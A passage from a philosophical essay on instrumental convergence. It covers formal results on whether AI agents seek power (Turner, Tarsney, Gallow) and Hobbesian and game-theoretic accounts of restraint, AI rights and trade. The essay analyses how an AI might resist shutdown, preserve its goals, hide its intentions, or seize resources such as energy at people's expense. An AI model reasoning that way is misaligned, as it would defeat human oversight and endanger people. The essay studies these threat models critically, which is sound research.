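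The losses from fighting can make a large difference to whether an agent should attack. According to the abstract of *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010), the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how an AI's expected benefit from cooperation compares with its prospects from successful and failed aggression. Suppose the calculator and the chess player hold 50 units each, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100 and leave the winner with the other 80. If achievement rises in proportion to units, an agent with a probability *p* of winning expects 80*p* units from the war. With an even chance it expects 40, so it does better to keep its 50. It should attack only if *p* is above 62.5 per cent. Two agents of similar strength would therefore leave each other alone even if neither cared about the other. Bostrom allowed that agents competing with others of similar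 power might not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and that poorly understood strategic considerations could qualify his whole account of resource acquisition.

The reply therefore depends on the agents being fairly evenly matched. If the calculator has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it expects 76 units from a war, and the chess player expects 4. Both would do better if the chess player handed over 30 of its 50 units, leaving it with 20 and the calculator with 80. This avoids a war, but the chess player still loses most of its share. The amount a weaker agent can keep depends on how much damage it could do in a war.

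It also assumes that harming others means fighting them. A builder who drains a marsh to put up houses harms the frogs without fighting them, and they add nothing to his costs. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people would be in the frogs' position. The comparison with animals of one species leaves out this case, since such animals are usually more evenly matched.

Whether an agent has better uses for its effort depends on what it wants and on how much is available elsewhere. Bostrom expected mature technology to make the resources of space very easy to obtain, because a single probe that could copy itself could begin colonising other star systems. An agent with so much available might not fight over one planet. But Bostrom also noted that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have taken everything, so the same abundance could start a race. Shulman suggested building systems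 whose demands take few resources to satisfy. For example, a calculator that already has the 50 units it needs to finish its work gains nothing from the other 50.

The weak may also be able to defend themselves with few resources. A talk summary on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), suggests that some weaker entities could coexist with stronger ones because certain problems are easier to pose than to solve. Anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard, and people use this difference to protect messages from much more powerful eavesdroppers. The suggestion rests on an unproved mathematical conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. It is also more convincing for secrets than for hardware, since a stronger agent that can't read the calculator's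 files can still cut off its electricity.

Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), objects that most people sometimes pursue money or power but very few seek control over all of humanity, so pessimists must show how much power agents would seek. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), thinks convergence is a better guide to behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The harms of fighting are also least likely to deter such agents, because nobody could retaliate after they won.

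Some people hope to prevent this by creating several superintelligences of roughly equal strength, so that none can dominate. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such systems might well agree to divide resources among themselves. The systems would then not want to divide them again with newcomers, and the agreement would give them no reason to leave anything for people too weak to take part in it.

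## How many agents the drives bind, and how strongly

The pessimists expect almost every capable agent to want more resources badly enough to take them from people. Foot and Kornblith also relied on reasons that nearly everyone has, but drew more hopeful conclusions. Both sides rely heavily on examples, and the pi calculator is an unusually convenient one because it has a single goal and can always use more hardware.

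Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together when they argue about the drives:

- Having a certain thing, such as money or power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it.
- They would pursue it to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

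Thorstad uses himself as an example against Bostrom's inference that agents would pursue a goal because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits he might occasionally bend these scruples, but he would not abandon them even for a very large gain.

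The pi calculator has no scruples, so the example doesn't apply to it directly. But even an agent with one goal may have reason not to pursue something that would help. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might serve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail. The calculator can face the same problem. Suppose it produces a million digits a day and its owner will retire it in 100 days. A second machine would double its output, but it would have to stop calculating for 60 days to get one. It would then produce only 80 million digits in the remaining 40 days, compared with 100 million if it had kept working. With 1,000 days left, it would produce 1.88 billion digits by going after the machine, instead of 1 billion. The machine would be useful in both cases, but the calculator ought to pursue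 it only in the second.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour seeking power. Most of their theorems build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, gets a reward in each, and tries to maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. In one example, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or an "off" state it can never leave. Each room contains several states the agent can move between.

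Turner and colleagues studied what "most" goals recommend by taking an assignment of rewards to states and considering the different ways of swapping those rewards around. They proved that if one part of the environment offers a copy of every possibility in another part, at least as many of the swapped goals favour going to the first part as to the second. An agent in the off state can only stay off, so most goals favour one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

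Thorstad replies that an agent that keeps its options open need not disempower anybody. In Turner's sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales could seek such power. Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there over entering either room. Engineers could then make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between being off and counting sheep in a thousand ways. But then the number of available states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, and the argument that it will avoid being off relied on that number.

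His other objection is that the theorem counts swapped values without considering how likely an agent is to have them. Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers produces the values of a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, most ways of swapping the numbers favour some crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. The process that gave him his values could not easily have shuffled them, and the same is true of a system that can learn what people value from reasonably well-chosen training. This is a good reason not to use the theorem to predict the behaviour of systems whose training we know something about, but it is a weaker reason when we know nothing about how an agent got its goals.

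### A goal drawn at random

Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents this kind of ignorance by a utility function drawn at random. His agent follows a branching path of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives it a certain probability of each outcome, and it picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney doubts the usual arguments that any sufficiently capable agent must choose in this way, but he assumes it for the sake of the proofs. He puts only three conditions on the random draw:

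- Swapping utilities between outcomes makes an assignment neither more nor less likely, so the draw doesn't favour any outcome.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the agent's.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent could give to the various outcomes. The simplest way for one position to give more power than another is to offer everything the other does and something else as well. For example, an agent might get an apple if it goes left, but a choice between an apple and a pear if it goes right. If it prefers pears, it goes right. If it prefers apples, it has no reason to favour either direction, and we can assume it tosses a coin. If it is equally likely to prefer either fruit, the chance that it goes right is 75 per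 cent. Tarsney proves that whenever one range strictly contains another in this way, a randomly drawn agent is more likely than not to choose the larger.

Tarsney gets a stronger result when one position extends the range in every direction. Suppose one branch gives an agent an apple, a pear or a plum with equal probability, and another lets it shift five percentage points of probability from any fruit to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the fruits prefers the second branch, and would run at least a small risk of something worse to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, though he admits that it is somewhat idealised to treat them as helping with every possible end. His argument for survival assumes less. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it, so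 survival rarely removes possibilities. Free information doesn't either, because the agent can ignore it.

Real choices, however, nearly always open some possibilities and close others. To compare more of them, Tarsney lets the outcomes change places, so that a choice between a pear and a plum can count as more power than a guaranteed apple. Under this wider comparison, the position with more power is not always more likely to attract a random agent, because its extra options may appeal only to agents who would have chosen it anyway. Tarsney can still prove that it is more likely to attract one if, after the outcomes have changed places, its range of options extends the smaller range in every direction.

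No ranking of this kind can cover every choice. An agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between two powers, a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the boost, it can raise one outcome's probability to a half, and the others have a sixth each. Tarsney's formulas give the following expected utilities.

| Agent | With the veto | With the boost |
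|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the veto because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the boost because it wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We can't determine from Tarsney's three conditions which kind of agent is more common, so we can't call either position more powerful and use that to predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

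The difficulty disappears if a third option lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. Both agents can then expect a utility of 1, the maximum, and would find almost complete control almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks we can predict more from convergence when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power. Even then, an agent might not try for it if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt would require it to give up too much. In a world of many strong agents, where none has a realistic chance of that much control, he thinks we may be able to predict fairly little from convergence.

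In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not defer to one another, as with the chess player and the pi calculator, Tarsney thinks one can have power only if the other has somewhat less. He leaves open exactly when seeking power involves disempowering others.

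### Three biases, and one item from Bostrom's list

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also draws an agent's desires at random but finds much less convergence. His agent has desires about complete histories of the world, including its own actions, and how much it values one history is independent of how much it values any other. Gallow proves that, given any two courses of action, such an agent is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. If its only choice is between resisting an engineer and letting her switch it off, it is just as likely to prefer being switched off as resisting.

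When there are more options, or when one choice leads to another, Gallow finds three biases. One is that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Compare an action certain to lead to one history with an action that could lead to any of four, each equally likely. The average of four random values tends to be closer to the middle than a single random value. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread in an action's expected value is proportional to √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …), where the *p*s are the probabilities of the histories it may lead to. The square root is 1 for the certain action and 1/2 for the other. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, their chances of being the best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

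The agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. For example, it may later have to choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would make it certain to choose the second. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers, so it is comparing the better of two histories with the single history in which it changes. If each of the three histories is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

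The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers an agent a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that it will prefer to wait on the first day. This bias doesn't always favour staying alive. In an example from Gallow, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play.

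Gallow finds a general bias towards only one of the five goals on Bostrom's list, goal-content integrity, and none towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. An agent might even be less likely to enhance its own mind, because enhancement leaves more to chance when the agent cannot foresee what it would choose afterwards. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

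When Gallow posted a draft online, a commenter objected that his models left out the most relevant actions, those by which agents acquire technology and resources to put themselves in a better position later. The commenter argued that nearly all of the best plans might begin with this step, even if no single plan that includes it is more likely to beat a single plan that doesn't. Gallow replied that his proofs hold for every decision and that two of his biases conflict in such cases. An upgrade may allow more plans, which counts in its favour, but it may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that one could design a case in which an upgrade made the agent's actions more effective without adding choices or uncertainty.

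A small case of this kind is easy to construct. An agent has two turns to set a dial that starts at 0. On each turn, it can move the dial one place up or down, or leave it alone. It can also spend its first turn on an upgrade that lets it set the dial to any whole number from −4 to 4 on its second. It therefore has nine plans with the upgrade and nine without. The agent's only goal is to have the dial end on a particular number from −4 to 4. It can reach all nine numbers with the upgrade but only the five from −2 to 2 without it. Upgrading never prevents the agent from reaching its goal, and it is necessary for four of the nine possible goals.

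If the agent instead has a separate, unrelated desire about each of the 18 histories, which include whether it upgraded, the advantage of upgrading disappears. Its favourite history is then as likely to be one of the nine without the upgrade as one of the nine with it.

The dispute is therefore mostly about which desires to count as goals. Other commenters objected that an agent would probably value similar histories similarly. If we knew how much a machine values a history containing a billion digits of pi but had no idea how much it values one with a billion and one, we would hardly say it was trying to calculate pi. Gallow can reply that he is taking the orthogonality thesis literally, and that an agent may care about how it gets its results. A machine might prefer calculating pi to spending time taking over people's atoms, even if the takeover would eventually produce more digits.

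The same question explains why Tarsney's results are more favourable to convergence. He counts an apple as the same outcome whether the agent gets it by going left or right. If outcomes included the direction the agent went, the two positions would have no outcomes in common, and one range could not contain the other.

How many agents the drives bind therefore depends on which goals we count. An agent that cares only about achieving a certain result will often have reason to gather the means to it, while an agent with arbitrary desires about whole histories may not. People mostly build machines to produce results, so the agents they are likely to build may be subject to these oughts more often than agents drawn at random. But this claim depends on information about what the agents want, and Bostrom had hoped to predict their behaviour without it. Thorstad similarly concludes that the argument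 needs substantive assumptions about an agent's motives, ability to learn and training.

### The timing problem

Gallow recovers only goal-content integrity, which Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague dispute in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to it.

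For example, suppose the calculator's goal changes at noon from computing digits of pi to playing chess. Until noon, it does everything it can to produce more digits. After noon, it no longer has that goal, so at no point does it neglect the means to a goal it has. Similarly, on one reading of Kant, the woman with the brother in San Francisco does nothing irrational if she gives up the visit instead of buying a ticket.

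A defender of Bostrom can answer that the force of the timing problem depends on how the goal changes. If the calculator has to press a button at 11.59 to replace its goal, it still wants digits when it presses, and it can foresee that pressing will lead to fewer of them. An agent that judges actions by their expected results, as Omohundro's does, should not press the button. For the same reason, it should not let an engineer press it if it could stop her without sacrificing anything. The timing problem is more convincing when a goal lapses, as when somebody gradually stops caring about a stamp collection, because no particular action can then be criticised.

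If an agent can lose a goal without being irrational, a near-universal imperative is a little easier to escape than it seemed. But an agent that switched from calculation to chess would still need hardware, so most of the imperatives that applied to it before would still apply.

### Better than which alternative?

Schroeder explained promotion by comparing an action with doing nothing, and Evers showed that this baseline works badly. Sharadin thinks other fixed baselines fail too. In one example, an academic called Artie has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes sporadically, and almost none if he never publishes. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance is about 91 per cent. If we use this figure as the baseline, publishing sporadically counts as working against tenure, even though it gives him a far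 better chance than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* if Pr(*G* | *A*) > Pr(*G* | *B*). Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

A claim about what an agent has reason to do can sound alarming if it leaves out the alternative. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. His neighbours don't need to worry unless those are likely to be his only options. Sharadin makes the same point about an agent's reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Nearly every agent has such a reason if the only alternative is to acquire none, but agents will seldom face that choice. People could make it rarer still by guaranteeing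 every agent, human or artificial, a basic income.

Sharadin denies that nearly every agent has a reason to seek extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources, though such a reason would be dangerous. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, he is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class does worse with too much money. Sharadin reaches the same result on a different account of promotion, which says that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. A larger fortune does not in itself make the world more like one in which he has his gum.

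Bostrom might answer with his example of an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps using more resources to check its count. Similarly, Sharadin could use a million dollars to pay the shopkeeper to stay open in case he was delayed, which might raise his chance of getting gum from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. But that is a very weak reason to acquire the million, and almost any inconvenience would outweigh it. In a footnote, Sharadin says that dangerous convergent reasons are probably extremely weak in most cases. So even if Bostrom is right that almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, that reason may be negligible for many agents.

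The pi calculator is different, because it can always turn more hardware into more digits. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended in this way. He adds that even an agent with such a goal might do better to pursue moderate amounts, because pursuing extreme amounts is harder and can go wrong in worse ways. The calculator with 100 days left was in this position. This second reply becomes less convincing as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent might find the pursuit quick and safe. Gallow cautions against taking that for granted. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent already assumes something about its desires.

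### What trained systems have pursued

Mathematics can't tell us which goals training produces. Thorstad therefore considers some experiments in which systems learned to pursue something their designers did not intend:

- An agent that got rewards for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.
- An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to want keys as well as open chests. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.
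- An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful chopped them down as fast as it could, and destroyed the forests in new environments.

The key-collecting agent's behaviour is better explained as a habit from training, in which collecting keys had regularly led to reward, than as the resource acquisition Omohundro would predict. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests would use them on the chests. These agents also don't show that different goals lead to the same means, since each had a different task and went wrong in a different way. Thorstad adds that many examples of this kind involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to showing the kind of goal that would lead an agent to disempower humanity.

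Thorstad thinks that language models are less likely to make such mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed some sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everybody, it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. It also told him that hoarding keys without opening chests would be counterproductive.

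These answers count against the idea that a capable system has to take its instructions literally. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would seek power. Thorstad asked the model what it would do, and a system may describe good conduct correctly but behave differently when it has a real task and opportunity. On Bostrom's view, a system could also understand what people value and not care about it.

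To test for convergence, an experimenter would need to give the same system several dissimilar tasks and offer it extra computing power in each, including some where the power would be useless. If the system took the power only where it helped, this would suggest that it was reasoning from its goal to the means. If it took the power every time, it might be repeating a habit from training or imitating the ambitious people and machines it had read about. If it turned down power that was useful and free, it probably had some other aim or scruple that counted for more, as Thorstad does when he leaves the bank alone.

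### How much an agent would sacrifice

An agent may seek resources without seeking so many that it ruins everyone else. Thorstad points out that imperfect goals aren't enough to explain why an agent would go that far. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, as researchers use the word, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. To do that, it would have to care far too little about people losing their power, or have another goal that could become valuable enough to outweigh the loss.

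The second possibility means that even a strong scruple might eventually be outweighed. Suppose the calculator considers taking power from people to be as bad as losing 200 trillion digits. If it could gain 99 trillion digits by taking over, it would leave people alone. If it later found that it could gain 1,000 trillion, it would take over, though it disliked the idea as much as before. A calculator would never be tempted like this if it placed no value on digits beyond the first 10 trillion, or if it refused to take power however much it could gain. Tarsney accepts that, because an agent could have a strong aversion to a particular means, we can't be certain that it would pursue it. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider it as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it.

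These oughts therefore vary in weight far more than Kant thought duties could. If an agent has modest goals, or several goals that limit one another, its reason to acquire resources may rarely determine what it does. The same kind of reason could override every other for an agent with one open-ended goal and a good chance of nearly complete control.

How much this variation matters depends on what the oughts are used for. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. A single agent with a strong enough reason to attempt a takeover is enough to justify fearing one. But self-interest can support common limits only if nearly every agent powerful enough to break them has a strong enough reason to comply.

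## When self-interest supports mutual restraint

Thomas Hobbes thought that people who want different things still have reason to accept the same limits. His premises were close to Bostrom's. In *Leviathan* (1651) he denied that people share a highest good, and he defined a man's power as his present means to get some future good, whatever he considers good. He thought that everyone keeps wanting more power, less from greed than from insecurity, because nobody can be sure of keeping what he has without acquiring more.

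### Theorems about staying alive

Where nobody keeps order, Hobbes argued, the safest course is to overpower other people before they can do the same. Even someone who would be content with a modest share has reason to attack. But nobody can expect to win such a war for long, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. From the wish to survive, Hobbes therefore derived a series of rules that he called laws of nature. The first three come to this:

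- Seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise use every advantage of war.
- Give up the right to take everything, provided others do too, and keep only as much liberty against them as you would allow them against you.
- Keep your agreements.

Hobbes said that people call these rules laws "improperly" unless they regard them as God's commands. Otherwise the rules are "conclusions or theorems" about how to preserve oneself, which makes them near-universal hypothetical imperatives. The second rule is also a shared constraint. People who follow "Save yourself" each have a different aim, but two people can pursue their aims by the same means because both can have peace at once, whereas Kant's two rulers could not both have Milan.

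But the reason for restraint is conditional. Hobbes thought that a man who kept the rules when nobody else did would make himself prey to others, so the rules always oblige us to want peace, but to act peacefully only when it is safe. He also imagined a fool who breaks agreements whenever it benefits him. Hobbes answered that the fool can join a group formed for mutual defence only if its members misjudge him, which he can't count on. This is a good answer to someone who needs the group, but a man who could defend himself alone would have less to fear from its members. Hobbes wanted a sovereign strong enough to punish anybody, including such a man.

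### What the devils need

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claimed that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of founding a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil needs general laws in order to survive but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. The task is to find a constitution under which their selfish intentions check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions. Kant therefore thought prudence could support civil laws, though it could never produce a moral law. He did not say what would happen if one devil were strong enough to ignore the constitution.

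In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart assumed that most people want to go on living, and added five facts about them. They can injure one another, are approximately equal in strength, have limited concern for others, depend on scarce resources, and have limited foresight and self-control. Given these facts, any lasting society needs rules that restrict violence, protect some form of property and hold people to their promises. Hart called these rules the minimum content of natural law.

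Hart stressed that the facts could have been different. Some animals have shells that protect them from their own kind, and if people became invulnerable to one another, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. By approximate equality he meant that no one is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. A pi calculator doesn't sleep, and one with copies on many machines has something like a shell. Hart thought that states are already too unequal for international law to work through organised punishment as domestic law does. He also observed that a society must protect some of its members but, as the history of slavery shows, need not protect them all.

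David Hume described the extreme case in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against our will. These creatures are as rational as Hobbes's laws of nature require, but they cannot make peace more useful to us than conquest.

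One of Hume's illustrations is the European treatment of the native peoples of America. He wrote that the Europeans' great superiority tempted them to imagine that they were dealing with creatures too weak to resist, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The stronger party judges for itself whether the weaker can resist, and it may judge wrongly. Hume's weak creatures can still hope for gentle treatment because human beings have some sympathy for others. An agent that cares only about digits of pi has none, so if people were in the creatures' position, neither justice nor sympathy would protect them. Kant's argument for helping others has the same difficulty with an agent that never needs help.

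### A game that one betrayal ends

There are many degrees of inequality between Hobbes's equals and Hume's helpless creatures. We can use a standard model from game theory to calculate how the reason for restraint changes as inequality grows. Suppose that the calculator and the chess player each run their own computers, and in every round each decides whether to raid the other's computers or leave them alone. The calculator's payoff is listed first.

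| | Chess player restrains itself | Chess player raids |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Calculator raids | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3. If they expect to meet again, each can hold back until the first raid and then raid in every later round. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It may be below 1 because the agent is impatient or because there may be no next round.

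An agent that always restrains itself gets 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*). If it raids now, it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint does at least as well as raiding if *δ* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. An agent that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of another round, and is otherwise patient, should leave its neighbour alone, even if it doesn't share the neighbour's goal or care what happens to the neighbour.

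Now suppose the calculator builds better defences, so that it suffers less when both raid. Everything else stays the same, including what it gets from cooperation.

| Calculator's payoff after cooperation breaks down | Discount factor at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1/2 |
| 2 | at least 2/3 |
| 4 | none |

In the last row the formula gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 4), or 2, and no discount factor can be that high. The calculator does better by raiding however patient it is, because peace is worth 3 a round and what follows a raid is worth 4. Its goal and the chess player's reason for wanting peace haven't changed. Restraint depends on how well the stronger party would do without it, so an agent can lose its reason for restraint just by becoming less vulnerable.

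The weaker party, the chess player, could respond by offering the calculator a larger share. If they divided the 6 points from cooperation so that the calculator got 4.5 and the chess player 1.5, both would still do better than after a breakdown, when they get 4 and 1. The calculator would then have reason to restrain itself at a discount factor of 0.5. But the chess player, which would get only 1.5 a round from cooperating, would need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to resist raiding. Peace is possible on these terms, but it is less fair, and the chess player has less reason to keep it than the calculator does, despite having made the concession. If the calculator could get 5 after a breakdown, no division of the 6 points would leave both better off.

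Mutual restraint also depends on detection. Suppose the chess player notices only some raids, and cooperation continues after the ones it misses. With the original payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2/3 if the chance of detection is one in two, and to about 0.91 if it is one in ten. For Kant's man with the unrecorded deposit, the chance is zero, so no amount of concern for the future gives him a reason to return it.

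Even two agents that are equal today may fail to cooperate if both know that they won't be equal later. Suppose that after the tenth round, the calculator's payoff after a breakdown will rise to 4 and it will start raiding. Neither agent then has any future cooperation to protect in the tenth round, so both should raid. That leaves them nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when the change will come can prevent this, because in each round there is still a good chance of cooperation in the next. Cooperation is never guaranteed, though, because an agent that expects its neighbour to raid forever does best to raid too.

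### Reading another agent's character

The philosopher David Gauthier hoped to show that restraint can benefit an agent even in a single round. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he distinguished straightforward maximisers, which take whatever action benefits them most, from constrained maximisers, which cooperate with those they expect to cooperate even when they could gain by cheating. If all agents can see one another's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 because nobody will cooperate with it. An agent that cares only about its own goal should therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser.

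Gauthier realised that real agents can't read one another perfectly, and worked out how accurate they would need to be. With the payoffs above, the answer depends on how many agents are constrained. If half are, they must recognise one another at least two and a half times as often as cheats exploit them. So if they recognise one another 80 per cent of the time, cheats can succeed at most 32 per cent of the time. If only a tenth of agents are constrained, the limit at the same recognition rate falls to about 12 per cent, because constrained agents then meet more cheats and fewer partners.

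Artificial agents might find this easier than people do, since one program can in principle inspect another's code. But an agent gains most by seeming constrained and then cheating, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to hide its intentions. The calculator might also be able to understand the chess player's code when the chess player can't understand the calculator's. The chess player could then prove that it is trustworthy but couldn't tell whether the calculator is. And an agent that can rewrite itself might adopt the disposition while it needs partners and remove it afterwards.

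Gauthier's argument also does not help those who have nothing to offer. A constrained maximiser cooperates only if it does better than it would if nobody cooperated, so a calculator that gets 4 without cooperation has no reason to settle for 3. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and some people with severe disabilities from birth. He also told a story about masters who free their slaves, hoping they will keep serving voluntarily. This would save the masters the cost of guards and spare the slaves the beatings, but once free, the former slaves see no reason to serve. Gauthier concluded that rational agents will keep only bargains that start from a position free of coercion. If so, masters should not expect much from such a bargain, but those who can afford guards still have no reason to dismiss them.

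### Contracts with machines

Hobbes relied on a sovereign to make agreements safe. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether ordinary courts could partly serve this purpose between people and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. They focus on moderately powerful systems, which people can't reliably control but which can't reliably overpower people. Under present law, such a system is property. Its owner has reason to replace it with one whose goals are closer to the owner's, and the system has reason to prevent this, so each has reason to strike first.

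The model is again a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0, but here an attack ends the game because each side would aim to disable the other permanently. Threatening the system with punishment adds no deterrence, since it already expects its owner to delete it.

Salib and Goldstein find a legal right not to be deleted to be a fragile remedy. If people respected the right and still made the system work for them, the system might get 1,500 points and people 3,500, and both would prefer this to war. But suppose that a surprise attack is worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000. The system must get more than 1,000 to obey, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer using the system to leaving it alone. Together they need more than 4,000 points, but there are only 3,999 to divide, so no version of the right works. People would also give something up every time they honoured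 the right, and the system would have reason to doubt that they would go on doing so.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them, all of which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy humanity would be unenforceable, because no human would be left to sue after a breach. But a court can enforce a contract to exchange some computing power for a vaccine, and the two sides can then make another. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a surprise attack would be worth 5,000 to the attacker, each side will have gained more from trading than from attacking after 1,667 trades.

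This calculation values future trades the same as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general only increase the number of trades required. But an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If *δ* is 0.999, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking yields more. If the parties made a thousand trades a day and discounted by the day, any *δ* above 0.4 would be enough. The proposal therefore works only if the agents are very patient or trade a great deal, and Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of agreements.

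Trust would still matter, because each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. In Salib and Goldstein's model, when peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, an agent should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one in six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think law can help here even if it doesn't change the payoffs, because granting the rights would show that people intend to trade.

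Some research suggests that commerce discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In another study, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support Kant's view that commerce and war do not go together. But people on both sides of these conflicts could hurt one another and had many interests in common, so the findings are weak evidence about how a much stronger trading partner with quite different goals would behave.

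### What people could sell

Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that a machine could have reason to buy services from people even if it were better than them at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 to do them in an hour, because she would otherwise give up $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that wants only to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power on primes.

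This works only if human labour doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by hiring them. If it is short of energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have reason to seize the power supply and let people starve.

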